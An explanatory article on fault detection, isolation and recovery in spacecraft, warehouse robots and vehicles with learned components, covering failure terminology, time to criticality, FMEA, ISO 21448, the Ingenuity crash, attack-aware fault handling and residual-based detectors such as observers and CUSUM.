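# Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) in robots and vehicles with learned components

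## What FDIR is and how the loop works

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the practice of detecting a fault in a machine, locating it, and returning the machine to safe or useful operation. Engineers build it into spacecraft, aircraft, industrial plants and robots. Some of it is hardware, such as a spare computer or a relay that cuts power to a motor. Much of the rest is software that compares measurements with expected values, and human operators also do part of the work. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) calls the wider discipline fault management, and parts of the agency have also called it fault protection, health management or redundancy management.

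Designers traditionally list in advance which parts can break and what would follow (failure mode analysis), then build monitors and responses to match. This practice suits a robot that uses a neural network to see or move less well, because the network's behaviour comes from training data and nobody can list all the ways it may go wrong. How much of the traditional practice carries over depends on the stage of the loop.

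The ideas behind FDIR came from fault-tolerant computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis combined error detection, diagnosis and recovery with the use of redundant circuits to hide faults, and from 1980 a joint committee of two professional bodies worked on a common vocabulary. Space agencies wrote down their own practice much later. NASA's handbook, dated April 2012, is a draft marked not for use before approval. The European Space Agency's *SAVOIR FDIR Handbook* (2019), from its programme for common spacecraft electronics, collects good practice but is not binding. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) presents the next issue of the handbook and still lists FDIR based on artificial intelligence among the open topics.

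### Fault, error and failure

One example is a wheeled robot with an arm that fetches boxes in a warehouse. A learned policy, meaning a neural network trained to turn camera images and other readings into movements, controls both the wheels and the arm. The robot's top speed is 2 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. An encoder on each driven wheel emits pulses as the wheel turns, and the drive controller uses these pulses to compute speed and distance.

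Suppose a solder joint in one encoder has a hairline crack. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms for what can follow. The crack is the **fault**, the underlying cause. As long as the joint conducts, the fault is dormant and the robot works normally. When the robot crosses a rough patch of floor, vibration opens the crack and the encoder drops pulses, so the controller's record of distance travelled is too short. That wrong internal state is the **error**. If the robot relies on it, drives past its stopping point and hits a rack, that departure from correct service is the **failure**.

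The same chain repeats at every scale. An encoder's job is to report how the wheel turns, so it fails as soon as it sends a wrong count, even though the robot as a whole has not failed. To the drive controller, the encoder's failure is an external fault. The encoder's maker can therefore call the event a failure while the robot's designer calls it a fault, and both are right. NASA warns that requirements documents often mix up these words, and that the resulting misreadings can leave hidden faults in a design.

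Many errors never become failures. The robot may finish its run without using the wrong distance, or a position fix from the cameras may overwrite it before anything depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that redundancy in the design, intended or not, can also keep an error from becoming a failure. FDIR acts after an error occurs and before it causes a failure.

NASA also uses the term "anomaly" for performance that is unexpected but not necessarily unacceptable. An odd power reading is an anomaly even if it doesn't harm the spacecraft. Coolant running out on schedule is a failure, but it isn't an anomaly because it was expected. A detector that flags unusual readings will therefore raise some alarms about harmless things and miss some failures that look ordinary.

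### The loop, stage by stage

Detection turns measurements into alarms. In the robot, software can estimate the wheel's speed from the motor's voltage and current, then subtract the speed the encoder measures. The difference, called a residual, is near zero when everything is working normally. NASA divides detection into a threshold, a filter and a notification. For example, suppose the motor readings imply 2.0 m/s and the encoder reads 1.4 m/s. The residual is 0.6 m/s, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3 m/s. One bad sample might be electrical noise, so a typical filter, the three-strike counter, waits for three consecutive samples over the threshold before it passes on the alarm. Detectors have no access to the machine's true state, only to measurements that can be inaccurate or faulty.

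Designers can set such thresholds to detect the known signature of a known fault, or to raise an alarm when a function has degraded more than they consider acceptable, whatever the cause. NASA recommends that requirements include a "safety net" of the second kind to catch situations that the failure mode analysis missed. This approach looks more promising for learned components, whose faults nobody can list.

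Isolation uses the alarm and other readings to list possible causes. The encoder or its cable might be faulty, or the wheel might really be slow because something has jammed it. A slow wheel would make the robot veer towards that side, and the gyroscope, which measures turning, would register it. If the gyroscope shows no turn, or a turn the other way, the wheel is probably fine. That leaves the encoder and its cable, which no onboard reading can tell apart. Engineers call such a set an ambiguity group. Here the ambiguity does no harm, because the remedy in either case is to stop using that encoder's signal. NASA distinguishes isolation (where the cause is) from identification (what the cause is) and notes that an effective response often does not need identification.

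The next step, which the acronym leaves out, is deciding how to respond. Given the suspected faults, the software or a person has to work out which functions the robot has lost and how far the damage could spread, and then choose among the available responses. Very often the engineers made that choice years earlier, and the software only looks up the response they assigned to each alarm.

The last stage receives a command and changes the machine in response. NASA groups the responses into masking, recovery and goal change. Masking keeps a wrong value from spreading, as when a voting circuit compares three encoders on one shaft and outvotes the bad one. Such voting performs detection, isolation, decision and recovery in one mechanism. Recovery restores the lost function, for instance by a restart or a switch to a spare. A goal change gives up part of what the machine was doing to protect the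 rest, as when the robot abandons its delivery and stands still.

The system then keeps monitoring the residual to check whether the response worked. Operators may also conclude that the model behind the residual was wrong and adjust it so that the same reading doesn't raise an alarm next time. NASA considers this adjustment necessary but dangerous, because before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, people had come to treat some warning signs as normal.

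### Levels of recovery and safe mode

A large machine does not run one such loop but many, stacked in layers. ESA's Solar Orbiter, which observes the Sun from as close as 0.28 times the Earth's distance, is a well-documented case. Radio signals take minutes to reach it, and it must be able to look after itself for up to 76 days without contact. *FDIR hierarchy*, the published table of its fault handling, has five levels:

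| Level | What reacts | What triggers it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit itself, such as a sensor or an instrument | Built-in tests and the unit's internal monitoring | The unit recovers internally and the central software need not act |
| 2 | Central software | Monitors on units, subsystems and instruments | Reconfigure the subsystem or switch to a redundant unit |
| 3 | Central software, which sends an alarm to a reconfiguration module | Alarms generated in software | Reboot the processor, or switch to the redundant processor and enter survival mode |
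| 4 | The reconfiguration module in the onboard computer | Alarms generated in hardware | Switch to the redundant processor and enter survival mode |
| 5 | Ground controllers | Monitoring on the ground | Carry out recovery procedures and resume normal operations |

The rule is to handle a failure at the lowest level that can deal with it. A sensor that resets itself disturbs nothing else, whereas switching processors and entering survival mode halts the planned observations. Higher levels take over when a lower one has failed or run out of spares. Crashed software cannot be relied on to report its own crash, which is a good reason for the hardware alarms at level 4.

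Survival mode is Solar Orbiter's last fallback. The spacecraft drops its schedule, switches off nonessential equipment, and turns its heat shield to the Sun. It then tries to move up to safe mode, in which it regains full control of its orientation and waits for instructions. Ground operators are responsible for returning it to normal operations. NASA calls this kind of response safing and regards the safing strategy as perhaps the most important decision a fault management engineer makes to reduce risk. A good strategy covers dangerous conditions such as loss of power or orientation whatever their cause, even if nobody could think of a possible cause.

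This scheme is designed to be robust to single failures. It does not cover a second failure in the same equipment, or one in different equipment soon after the first. The designers also allowed for the possibility that the fault handling itself is the problem. After repeated alarms, true or false, the spacecraft falls back on a stripped-down configuration stored in memory, with automatic FDIR disabled so that it cannot interfere.

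The warehouse robot could have a similar ladder. A motor drive might clear its own overcurrent trip, the main computer might stop using a bad encoder, and a separate safety circuit might cut drive power if the main computer stopped responding. At the top is a technician, who can walk over to the robot but could not reach a spacecraft in deep space.

### Stopping safely and keeping going

Survival mode is an example of **fail-safe** design, in which a machine keeps only a critical subset of its functions after a failure. A **fail-operational** machine continues without loss of function. Solar Orbiter has both, since a redundant unit can often take over without interrupting the schedule, which stops only for major failures.

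Whether a machine needs a fail-safe or a fail-operational design depends on what happens if it stops. NASA singles out critical events such as launch, orbit insertion and docking, which usually require a fail-operational response. A probe that shuts down its engine halfway through orbit insertion and waits for instructions will fly past the planet. The warehouse robot can usually brake, so a fail-safe design is enough most of the time. But a safe state can be hard to define, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box at full reach above someone's head.

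Fail-operational design costs more because something has to take over the lost function at once. Its protection is also easy to overestimate. A claim that a system tolerates failures means little unless the designer specifies which ones. Three identical computers that vote can tolerate the random breakdown of one, but not a design flaw that all three share. NASA describes an unspecified claim of tolerance as potentially dangerous because managers may take it to cover every failure.

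### Time to criticality

A correct response that comes too late is of little use. NASA describes a race between the loop and the spreading effects of the fault, and gives the name **time to criticality** to the time those effects need to reach the point at which they irrevocably compromise an objective. The point of no return can come well before the visible harm. A probe with a leaking tank may have lost its mission on the day when too little propellant remains, although the shortage will not show until it reaches its target months or years later. The condition on the loop is:

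detection time + isolation time + recovery time < time to criticality

Suppose that the robot is moving at 2 m/s and a person stands 3 m ahead when the encoder begins to drop pulses. The distance count runs short, so the robot will not brake where it should. At constant speed it would reach the person after 1.5 seconds, but the critical moment comes earlier. From a speed *v*, with deceleration *a*, a vehicle needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which here is 4/4 = 1 m. That leaves 2 m of free travel, and at 2 m/s the robot covers 2 m in 1 second. In general, for a person at distance *d*:

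time to criticality = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

Every step before the brakes start to slow the robot has to fit into that second. As an illustration, the reading might take 0.05 s to arrive, a three-strike counter at ten samples a second 0.3 s, the comparison with the gyroscope 0.4 s, the decision 0.05 s and the brake mechanism 0.15 s. The total is 0.95 s, and the robot stops just short of the person. If an engineer raises the counter to five strikes to reduce false alarms, the total becomes 1.15 s, and the robot is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reaches the person. If the robot instead keeps the three-strike counter but skips isolation (the gyroscope comparison) and brakes as soon as the counter raises the alarm, the total falls to 0.55 s. The time saved is the argument for stopping first and diagnosing afterwards, and spacecraft commonly enter safe mode this way, before the cause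 is known.

A fault can also reduce the time available to respond to it. If the speed limit relies on an encoder that reads 20 per cent low, the robot will travel at 2.5 m/s. It then needs about 1.56 m to stop, and the time to criticality falls from 1 second to less than 0.6. The largest fault is not always the worst case. NASA gives the example of a small propellant leak, which may go undetected for so long that it loses more propellant than a large one. Similarly, an encoder that loses a few pulses in every hundred may stay under the detection threshold all day, whereas a dead encoder is easy to detect.

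Some faults are too fast for any arrangement of the loop. NASA's *HR-37* requires space systems to be able to isolate and recover from faults that would lead to catastrophe, but NASA acknowledges that not all such faults can be detected or isolated in time, and that recovery may be impossible even after isolation. In that case, isolation alone must prevent the catastrophe. "Isolation" here is closer to keeping a fault from spreading, which NASA's fault management handbook calls containment, than to locating it.

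If designers can't make the loop faster, they can lengthen the time to criticality. For example, the warehouse robot stops in 0.25 m when it travels at 1 m/s, so if a person is 3 m ahead, it has 2.75 seconds before it must brake instead of 1.

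## Fault models and what learned components add to them

The cracked encoder was an easy case because engineers know that encoders drop pulses. Engineers put such knowledge into a **fault model**, the list of faults that the designers want the machine to handle, with their effects and assumed likelihoods. A fault missing from the model gets a generic response, such as safe mode, or no response.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

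The usual way to draw up the list is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts go through the machine part by part and write down the ways in which each part can stop doing its job, which are its failure modes. They trace what each mode does to neighbouring parts and then to the whole machine, and they note how the machine would detect it and how it should respond. Many teams also score each mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and work on the highest scores first. Three rows for the warehouse robot might look like this:

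| Failure mode | Effect | Means of detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel encoder drops pulses | Distance count runs short and the robot brakes too late | Speed implied by the motor differs from encoder speed by more than 0.3 m/s for three samples | Brake, then stop using that encoder |
| Brake on one wheel does not engage | Longer stopping distance, and the robot pulls to one side | Brake test at the start of each shift; measured deceleration below 2 m/s² | Stop with the motors and withdraw the robot from service |
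| Gripper loses pressure | The box slips and may fall on someone | Pressure sensor reads below a set value | Stop, lower the arm and call a technician |

Each row is easy to check. A tester can disconnect the encoder to see whether the alarm goes off, and can estimate the fault's likelihood from the repair records of thousands of similar encoders.

NASA's warning about mixed-up terms also applies to such tables, because standards define them differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses a software-engineering vocabulary in which an error, often a human mistake, appears in the software as a fault. Avižienis and colleagues instead define a fault as the cause of an error.

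### Four assumptions

FMEA works well when analysts can list the failure modes, someone has specified correct behaviour so that departures from it are recognisable, faults mostly occur singly and independently, and the component doesn't change apart from wear. An encoder meets all four conditions reasonably well, but the neural network that finds people in the robot's camera images meets them less well.

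Judged only by its outputs, the network has few failure modes. It can miss a person, report one who is not there, or put a person in the wrong place. Safety analysts already work this way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a fault tree, a diagram of how basic events combine into a system failure, for an alert that depends on a learned sign classifier. The tree treats insufficient performance by the classifier as a basic event, separate from random hardware failure. But nobody can list all the conditions that cause such an event. The person may be crouching, half hidden by a pallet, or wearing the same orange as the racking. To keep the illustration simple, the analysis also assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for the sign, though in a real warehouse lookalikes would be among an analyst's first concerns.

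Engineers can write a specification for a learned component, up to a point. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. One example requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m along the road. No current perception system can meet this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. That conflicts with ISO 26262, the main road-vehicle standard for electronic faults, under which engineers are supposed to resolve every error they find. The requirement also doesn't define a pedestrian. Only the labelled training images do, so a labelling mistake effectively becomes part of the specification.

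The lack of a specification harms detection most. Computing a residual requires an expected value, and no formula gives the expected positions of people in a warehouse. A laser scanner can provide part of this information because it detects that something is present, but not what it is.

Learned components often violate the assumption that faults are independent. Two copies of one network on two computers make the same mistakes, and different networks trained on the same images probably share some of them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Mistakes also cluster in time. The three-strike counter relies on noisy samples rarely coming three in a row, but low sun through a loading door lasts for hundreds of camera frames, and the network may be wrong in most of them. Three consecutive detections are then much weaker evidence of a fault than three independent ones.

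The operator largely controls whether the component changes. If the operator freezes the network's weights (the numbers fitted in training), the network changes only when it is updated. A replacement encoder of the same type keeps the old one's row in the table, but an updated network may fail on images that the previous version handled, so the old test results are no longer sufficient. New packaging or lamps can have a similar effect without an update.

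### Rueß's argument for fault tolerance at runtime

Harald Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, makes a broader case. He argues that established safety standards, including ISO 26262 and its aviation counterpart DO-178C, presuppose deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating environment, a human operator to fall back on, and a system that does not learn after deployment. In his view none of this holds for the autonomous, learning machines he calls embodied systems. He lists where their uncertainty comes from:

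- the controller, which may be nondeterministic or use probabilistic algorithms
- the operating context, such as how many objects and actors are present and which ones
- the hazards and risks that go with that context
- the behaviour of learned components
- the safety envelope, meaning the limits within which operation is safe
- the machine's internal models
- the intentions, strategies and actions of other people and machines

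He goes further for learned components. Training infers a general model from particular observations, and no amount of evidence can prove an inductive conclusion, so the model and each of its predictions remain hypotheses. The training data may represent the operating context poorly. Training is also a random search, which can leave a network wrong even on examples it has seen. How the network generalises to new inputs is largely unpredictable. These uncertainties combine in ways that are themselves uncertain.

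Rueß considers two ways engineers might remove enough defects from a neural network before deployment. Testing finds many defects, but nobody knows how much confidence a given amount of testing justifies. One simple measure, the share of neurons that the tests activate, is useless because a single test case can activate all of them. Covering every branch is impractical because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Programs that search for inputs on which the network fails often find some, but a search that finds none usually provides no stated level of confidence that none exist.

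The other approach is symbolic analysis, which translates the network and a required property into logical constraints and checks whole sets of inputs at once. This can prove that the property holds for those inputs. Rueß reports that such methods typically did not scale to networks with millions of neurons, and that approximations made them faster but less precise. Symbolic methods also work on an abstract model of the network, so a proof can miss defects in the real program, such as rounding errors.

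He thinks that even if researchers solved every problem of specification and verification, they probably could not prove that the machine will operate safely and correctly under all conditions, because nobody knows its surroundings completely. Since some situations will always fall outside the guarantee, he considers fault tolerance at runtime crucial. He describes an FDIR scheme in which a monitor checks for violations of stated properties.

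The case for needing fault tolerance is strong, but it is less clear that fault tolerance will be sufficient. Rueß considers it an advantage that runtime verification needs no adaptation to learned components. That is true for a property such as "never faster than 2 m/s", which a monitor can check without any information about the network, but not for "every person in view has been detected", because the monitor would need information about who is there. The problem of specifying correct behaviour then shifts from the system's design to the monitor. Rueß himself says that there is no systematic understanding yet of what design-time analysis can achieve and how it should work together with runtime analysis.

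### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Rueß follows the field's common distinction between **aleatoric** uncertainty, which comes from inherently random effects, and **epistemic** uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more information can in principle reduce. Werling and colleagues give a pedestrian stepping into the lane as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since collecting data about such events does not make them rarer. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the diameter of a car's wheels, which the car needs to measure its speed. The diameter is uncertain at start-up and becomes better known as the car drives.

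The two kinds call for different remedies. If the warehouse robot's network does poorly on crouching people because it has seen few of them, more training images should help. If people sometimes step out from behind a rack without warning, more images won't prevent that, and the robot has to drive more slowly past the rack. The robot has no time to collect training data before it must brake, but it can sometimes reduce its ignorance on the spot. Rueß mentions systems that infer from an indirect cue that an object may be present and then act to confirm it. For example, a shadow on the floor could prompt the robot to slow down and turn its camera.

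Werling and colleagues use both kinds in a worked example. A car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Each individual miss is aleatoric. The true miss rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are epistemic, because 1,000 encounters do not pin them down. Averaging over what the rates might be gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even the sensor with a clean record gets a rate above zero. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

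*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the finished car as a black box. Knowing the design reduces the data they need by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the formula's assumption that the sensors fail independently, which is made for a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles. Suppose some condition, such as heavy spray, causes both the camera and the lidar to fail in one encounter out of 10,000. That alone gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, about nine times the calculated figure, and 1,000 encounters would most likely include no such case.

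Werling and colleagues add that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, and that separating them is not crucial for estimating risk, since both enter the same calculation. For FDIR, the distinction mainly helps in deciding what to do next.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A network can report "no person" when given a clear image of a person, even when its hardware and code are exactly as the designers intended. This raises the question of whether such an error counts as a fault.

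The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, in which ISO (2022) uses the term **functional insufficiency** instead of "fault" and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range. Either can go unnoticed until a **triggering condition**, a specific condition in a driving scenario, makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

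*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses an example that also applies easily to a warehouse. A self-driving car passes parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden between them. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. The paper traces the risk to an incomplete definition of the environment, which for the learned components means an incomplete definition of their inputs. One remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, a kind of requirement that would not belong in the FMEA row for an encoder.

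Engineers can also search for triggering conditions automatically. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes tests of a robot navigation system in simulated layouts with hidden areas, clutter and narrow passages. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety constraint at any moment of the run, for instance by coming too close to an obstacle. Engineers can repeat the test from the stored description of the layout. They can add each triggering condition they find to the fault model, but they can't tell from these finds how many remain.

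### Is a wrong output a fault?

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults built in during design, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. If nobody specified that a car should slow for potholes, then hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a component can therefore receive ISO 26262's lowest classification, which demands only ordinary quality management, and still contribute to a hazard without any electronic failure.

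The flaw is a fault under the definition given by Avižienis and colleagues, which covers any cause of an error, including mistakes made during development. An insufficiency also lies dormant until something activates it, as the cracked solder joint does.

Werling and colleagues object to the separation on practical grounds. Keeping two frameworks consistent takes effort, and they point out that missing a pedestrian is not the system's intended behaviour. They argue that the separation works as long as a driver is watching. A lane-keeping system then needs only a simple limit on its steering force to prevent violent swerves, because the driver corrects mild ones. Field tests can show that mild swerves are rare enough, for example one in 1,000 hours. Without an attentive driver, as in the warehouse robot, the perception system has to meet high demands for both faults and performance, and much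 of the development work is the same for both.

Designers of an FDIR loop can treat a network's wrong output as a fault, as long as they don't expect the usual remedies to work. A planner that wrongly receives "no person" is in the same position as a drive controller that receives a wrong count. But a restart reloads the same network, and an identical spare will miss the same person. Isolation may trace the fault to the network without finding anything in it to replace. The error may also disappear when the robot turns away from the glare, then return the next afternoon. A different source of information or a slower, more limited way of operating helps at runtime, while retraining comes later.

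### Ingenuity's last flight

A machine can fail this way without any learned component. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity made its 72nd and last flight on 18 January 2024. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the plan was a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. Images received six days after the flight showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

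Ingenuity navigated with an algorithm that was not learned. It tracked rocks, ridges and other features through images from a downward-facing camera and used their relative motion to calculate the helicopter's position, velocity and orientation, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). JPL, which built the helicopter, had designed the algorithm for flat, pebbly ground and at most five flights. By flight 72, the helicopter was among steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

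The investigators could not settle the cause from so far away, and several scenarios fit the data. In the one they consider most likely, poor velocity estimates let the helicopter touch down with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a ripple, then pitched and rolled, and the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades until all four snapped. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, told a conference that the root cause was degraded navigation over bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

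In this scenario, nothing was broken until the helicopter touched the ground. In ISO's terms, the bland sand was the triggering condition and the tracker's dependence on texture was the performance insufficiency. A second camera of the same kind would have imaged the same sand. At most about 12 seconds passed between the loss of tracking and the landing, and a helicopter in the air cannot brake to a stop and wait.

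The engineers could at least say where the tracker would fail, which was over terrain with too little visible texture. They had also partly anticipated the danger, since four weeks earlier flight 70 had crossed the widest stretch of such terrain yet. Nobody can describe the limits of a large neural network as completely, so its operators may not know when they are approaching them.

### Attackers

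FMEA treats faults as accidents, and *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) criticises FDIR for doing the same. It argues that FDIR assumes known, bounded failure modes and models neither an adversary's intent nor the combined effect of a coordinated attack that compromises several devices at once. FDIR also neglects that a device can be vital for one task and irrelevant to another.

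The encoder check shows why intent matters. It assumes that the encoder and motor readings will not both be wrong and still agree. An intruder who can change both can make them agree on 1.4 m/s while the robot travels at 2.0 m/s, so the residual stays at zero. A random fault would almost never produce this combination, which is why an attacker would choose it.

Imrell and colleagues propose a check that starts from an intrusion detector, which gives each device a score for how likely it is to be compromised. Devices above a threshold form the set *S*, and the threshold is lower for devices that the current task requires. The software then asks three questions:

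- Is every device that the task or the robot's safety goals strictly require outside *S*?
- Is overall performance still above a minimum, given everything in *S*?
- If either answer is no, can the robot isolate or replace some devices in *S* so that both become yes?

The robot carries on if the first two answers are yes, applies the fix if only the third is yes, and otherwise halts or enters a safe state. The second question covers cases that the first misses, since a robot that loses several useful but non-required devices may still be able to attempt its task but not do it properly.

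In eight attack scenarios on a simulated robot, the software behaved as its definitions required. The scenarios modelled the effects of attacks and included no real intrusions, so the experiment is no evidence that the method would stop a capable attacker. The method also relies on the intrusion detector, which such an attacker would try to evade.

The criticism of FDIR is fair for fault models, especially for designs like Solar Orbiter's that aim to survive single failures. It applies less to safing, which does not require identifying the cause of a problem. For example, a separate safety circuit that cuts drive power when a scanner detects an obstacle works whether a crack or an intruder caused the wrong speed, as long as the intruder cannot access the circuit.

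### Classes of fault in a learned system

A fault model for a robot with learned components needs more classes than an FMEA of its hardware would include. In an **input shift**, the robot meets something unlike its training data, which an out-of-distribution detector may detect. This is easy to confuse with a **model error**, a wrong answer to an ordinary input, which gives such a detector nothing unusual to find. With a **wrong objective**, the network does well what its training rewarded, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. An **interaction** fault arises between parts that each work as specified. ISO's example is a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active.

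The last column of the table lists the road-vehicle standard that best fits each class, based on ISO's overview of hazard causes. These standards do not apply to warehouse robots, but they point to the relevant engineering practice. One incident can belong to several classes, as when an attacker creates an input shift.

| Class | Example in the warehouse robot | Would a restart or an identical spare help? | Closest standard |
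|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A solder joint in an encoder cracks | A spare would | ISO 26262 |
| Software | A memory leak slows the drive controller until commands arrive late | A restart would for a while; a spare has the same bug | ISO 26262 |
| Input shift | A new floor coating reflects the lamps in a way no training image showed | No | ISO 21448 |
| Model error | The network misses a crouching person although it saw many in training | No | ISO 21448 |
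| Wrong objective | Training rewarded fast deliveries, and the robot passes too close to people | No | ISO 21448, as an insufficiency of specification |
| Interaction between parts | The arm swings a heavy box outwards while the wheels brake, and the robot tips over | No | ISO 21448, if no part is faulty |
| Attack | An intruder alters encoder and motor readings together | Only if the intruder cannot reach the spare | ISO/SAE 21434 |

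## Detecting physical faults from models and sensor data

The encoder check in the first section used a residual, which in general is the measurement *y* minus the value *ŷ* that a model of the healthy machine predicts:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, splits detection into computing residuals and deciding whether they indicate a fault. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, argue that designers can make the whole detector robust by making the residual computation robust. Both works use **analytical redundancy**, meaning known relations between signals that let designers check one sensor against another of a different type, so a machine can have fewer duplicate sensors.

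### Parity relations and observers

Suppose the warehouse robot also has an accelerometer, and its software reads speed *v* and acceleration *a* every *T* seconds. On a healthy robot, each new speed equals the previous speed plus *T* times the acceleration. An equation of this kind between measurements is a **parity relation**. Moving everything to one side gives a residual:

*r*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − *v*(*k*−1) − *Ta*(*k*−1)

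An **observer** instead runs a model alongside the machine and uses each residual to correct the model's estimate. For the same two sensors:

*r*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − *v̂*(*k*)

*v̂*(*k*+1) = *v̂*(*k*) + *Ta*(*k*) + *hr*(*k*)

The gain *h*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the estimate follows the speed sensor.

Suppose the encoder suddenly starts reading 0.6 m/s too low. The parity residual jumps to −0.6 for a single sample. After that, *v*(*k*) and *v*(*k*−1) contain the same error, which cancels, so a three-strike counter would never raise an alarm. With *h* = 0.1, the observer's residual also starts at −0.6 but shrinks by a tenth with each sample. Its magnitude stays above the 0.3 m/s threshold for seven samples, then falls below it as the observer's estimate approaches the wrong speed.

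Chow also describes a third method, which predicts speed from the accelerometer alone after the first reading. An encoder error then stays in the residual for as long as the error lasts. But accelerometer noise accumulates in the prediction, so the software has to restart it from time to time.

| Fault | Parity residual | Observer residual | Prediction from acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reading wrong by *b* | *b* for one sample, then zero | Starts at *b*, then fades | *b* until the next restart |
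| Acceleration reading wrong by *c* | Constant at −*Tc* | Settles at −*Tc*/*h* | Grows by −*Tc* with every sample |

The motor check from the first section uses a relation that holds at each instant, so its residual doesn't fade. But its model becomes less accurate as the motor warms up, because the electrical resistance rises, causing drift in the speed calculated from voltage and current. In a similar example from Chow, aerodynamics relates an aircraft's speed to its acceleration, but engineers know that function only from measurements and it can be rather inaccurate. The kinematic relation, that acceleration is the rate of change of speed, is exact, so a detector built on it is insensitive to errors in the aerodynamic model. Chow and Willsky treat the choice of relation as an optimisation problem, in which the designer picks the one that noise and modelling errors disturb least in the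 worst case.

### Setting the threshold

Noise keeps even a good residual from being exactly zero. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s, the robot's threshold of 0.3 m/s is a 3-sigma limit. With no fault present, the residual exceeds this limit in either direction with probability 0.0027. At 100 samples a second, that gives about 970 false alarms an hour.

Requiring five consecutive exceedances lowers the false-alarm probability to 0.0027⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is one false alarm in roughly 2,200 years of operation. It also delays detection of a large fault by four samples, or 40 ms.

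This calculation assumes that noise is independent from one sample to the next, but vibration from a rough floor or an error in the motor model can easily last for many samples. Suppose that after one exceedance the next sample also exceeds the limit with probability 0.8. The 970 exceedances an hour then come in about 190 clusters, of which about 80 last for five samples or more. The counter therefore gives about 80 false alarms an hour instead of the calculated one in 2,200 years. Engineers should estimate the false alarm rate from long recordings of the healthy machine instead of multiplying probabilities.

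The delay also depends on the size of the fault. A fault that shifts the residual by exactly 3σ puts only half the samples over the limit. It then takes 0.62 s on average to get five in a row, compared with 0.02 s for a single exceedance. The robot in the first section had 1 second to start braking, so the counter alone would use more than half of it. Chow considers the trade-off unavoidable because a detector that responds quickly to abrupt changes is necessarily sensitive to noise.

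### CUSUM for small, lasting faults

A counter discards information, since it treats a residual of 2.9σ in the same way as a residual of zero. The cumulative sum test, or **CUSUM**, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

*s*(*k*) = max(0, *s*(*k*−1) + *r*(*k*)/σ − κ)

The software raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a limit *L*, and a second sum with the sign of *r* reversed detects shifts in the other direction. The allowance κ pulls the sum back towards zero while the machine is healthy, but a lasting shift larger than κσ makes the sum climb. Designers usually set κ to half the smallest shift they want to detect, measured in units of σ.

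An encoder that loses five of every hundred pulses reads 0.1 m/s low at 2 m/s, a shift of only 1σ. For κ = 0.5 and *L* = 15, a standard approximation gives an average detection time of about 0.3 s and one false alarm in about 29 hours, assuming independent Gaussian noise. A fixed limit on single samples would have to be about 5.3σ to give as few false alarms. It would take 22 minutes on average to detect the fault, while the five-strike counter with its 3σ limit would take 19 days.

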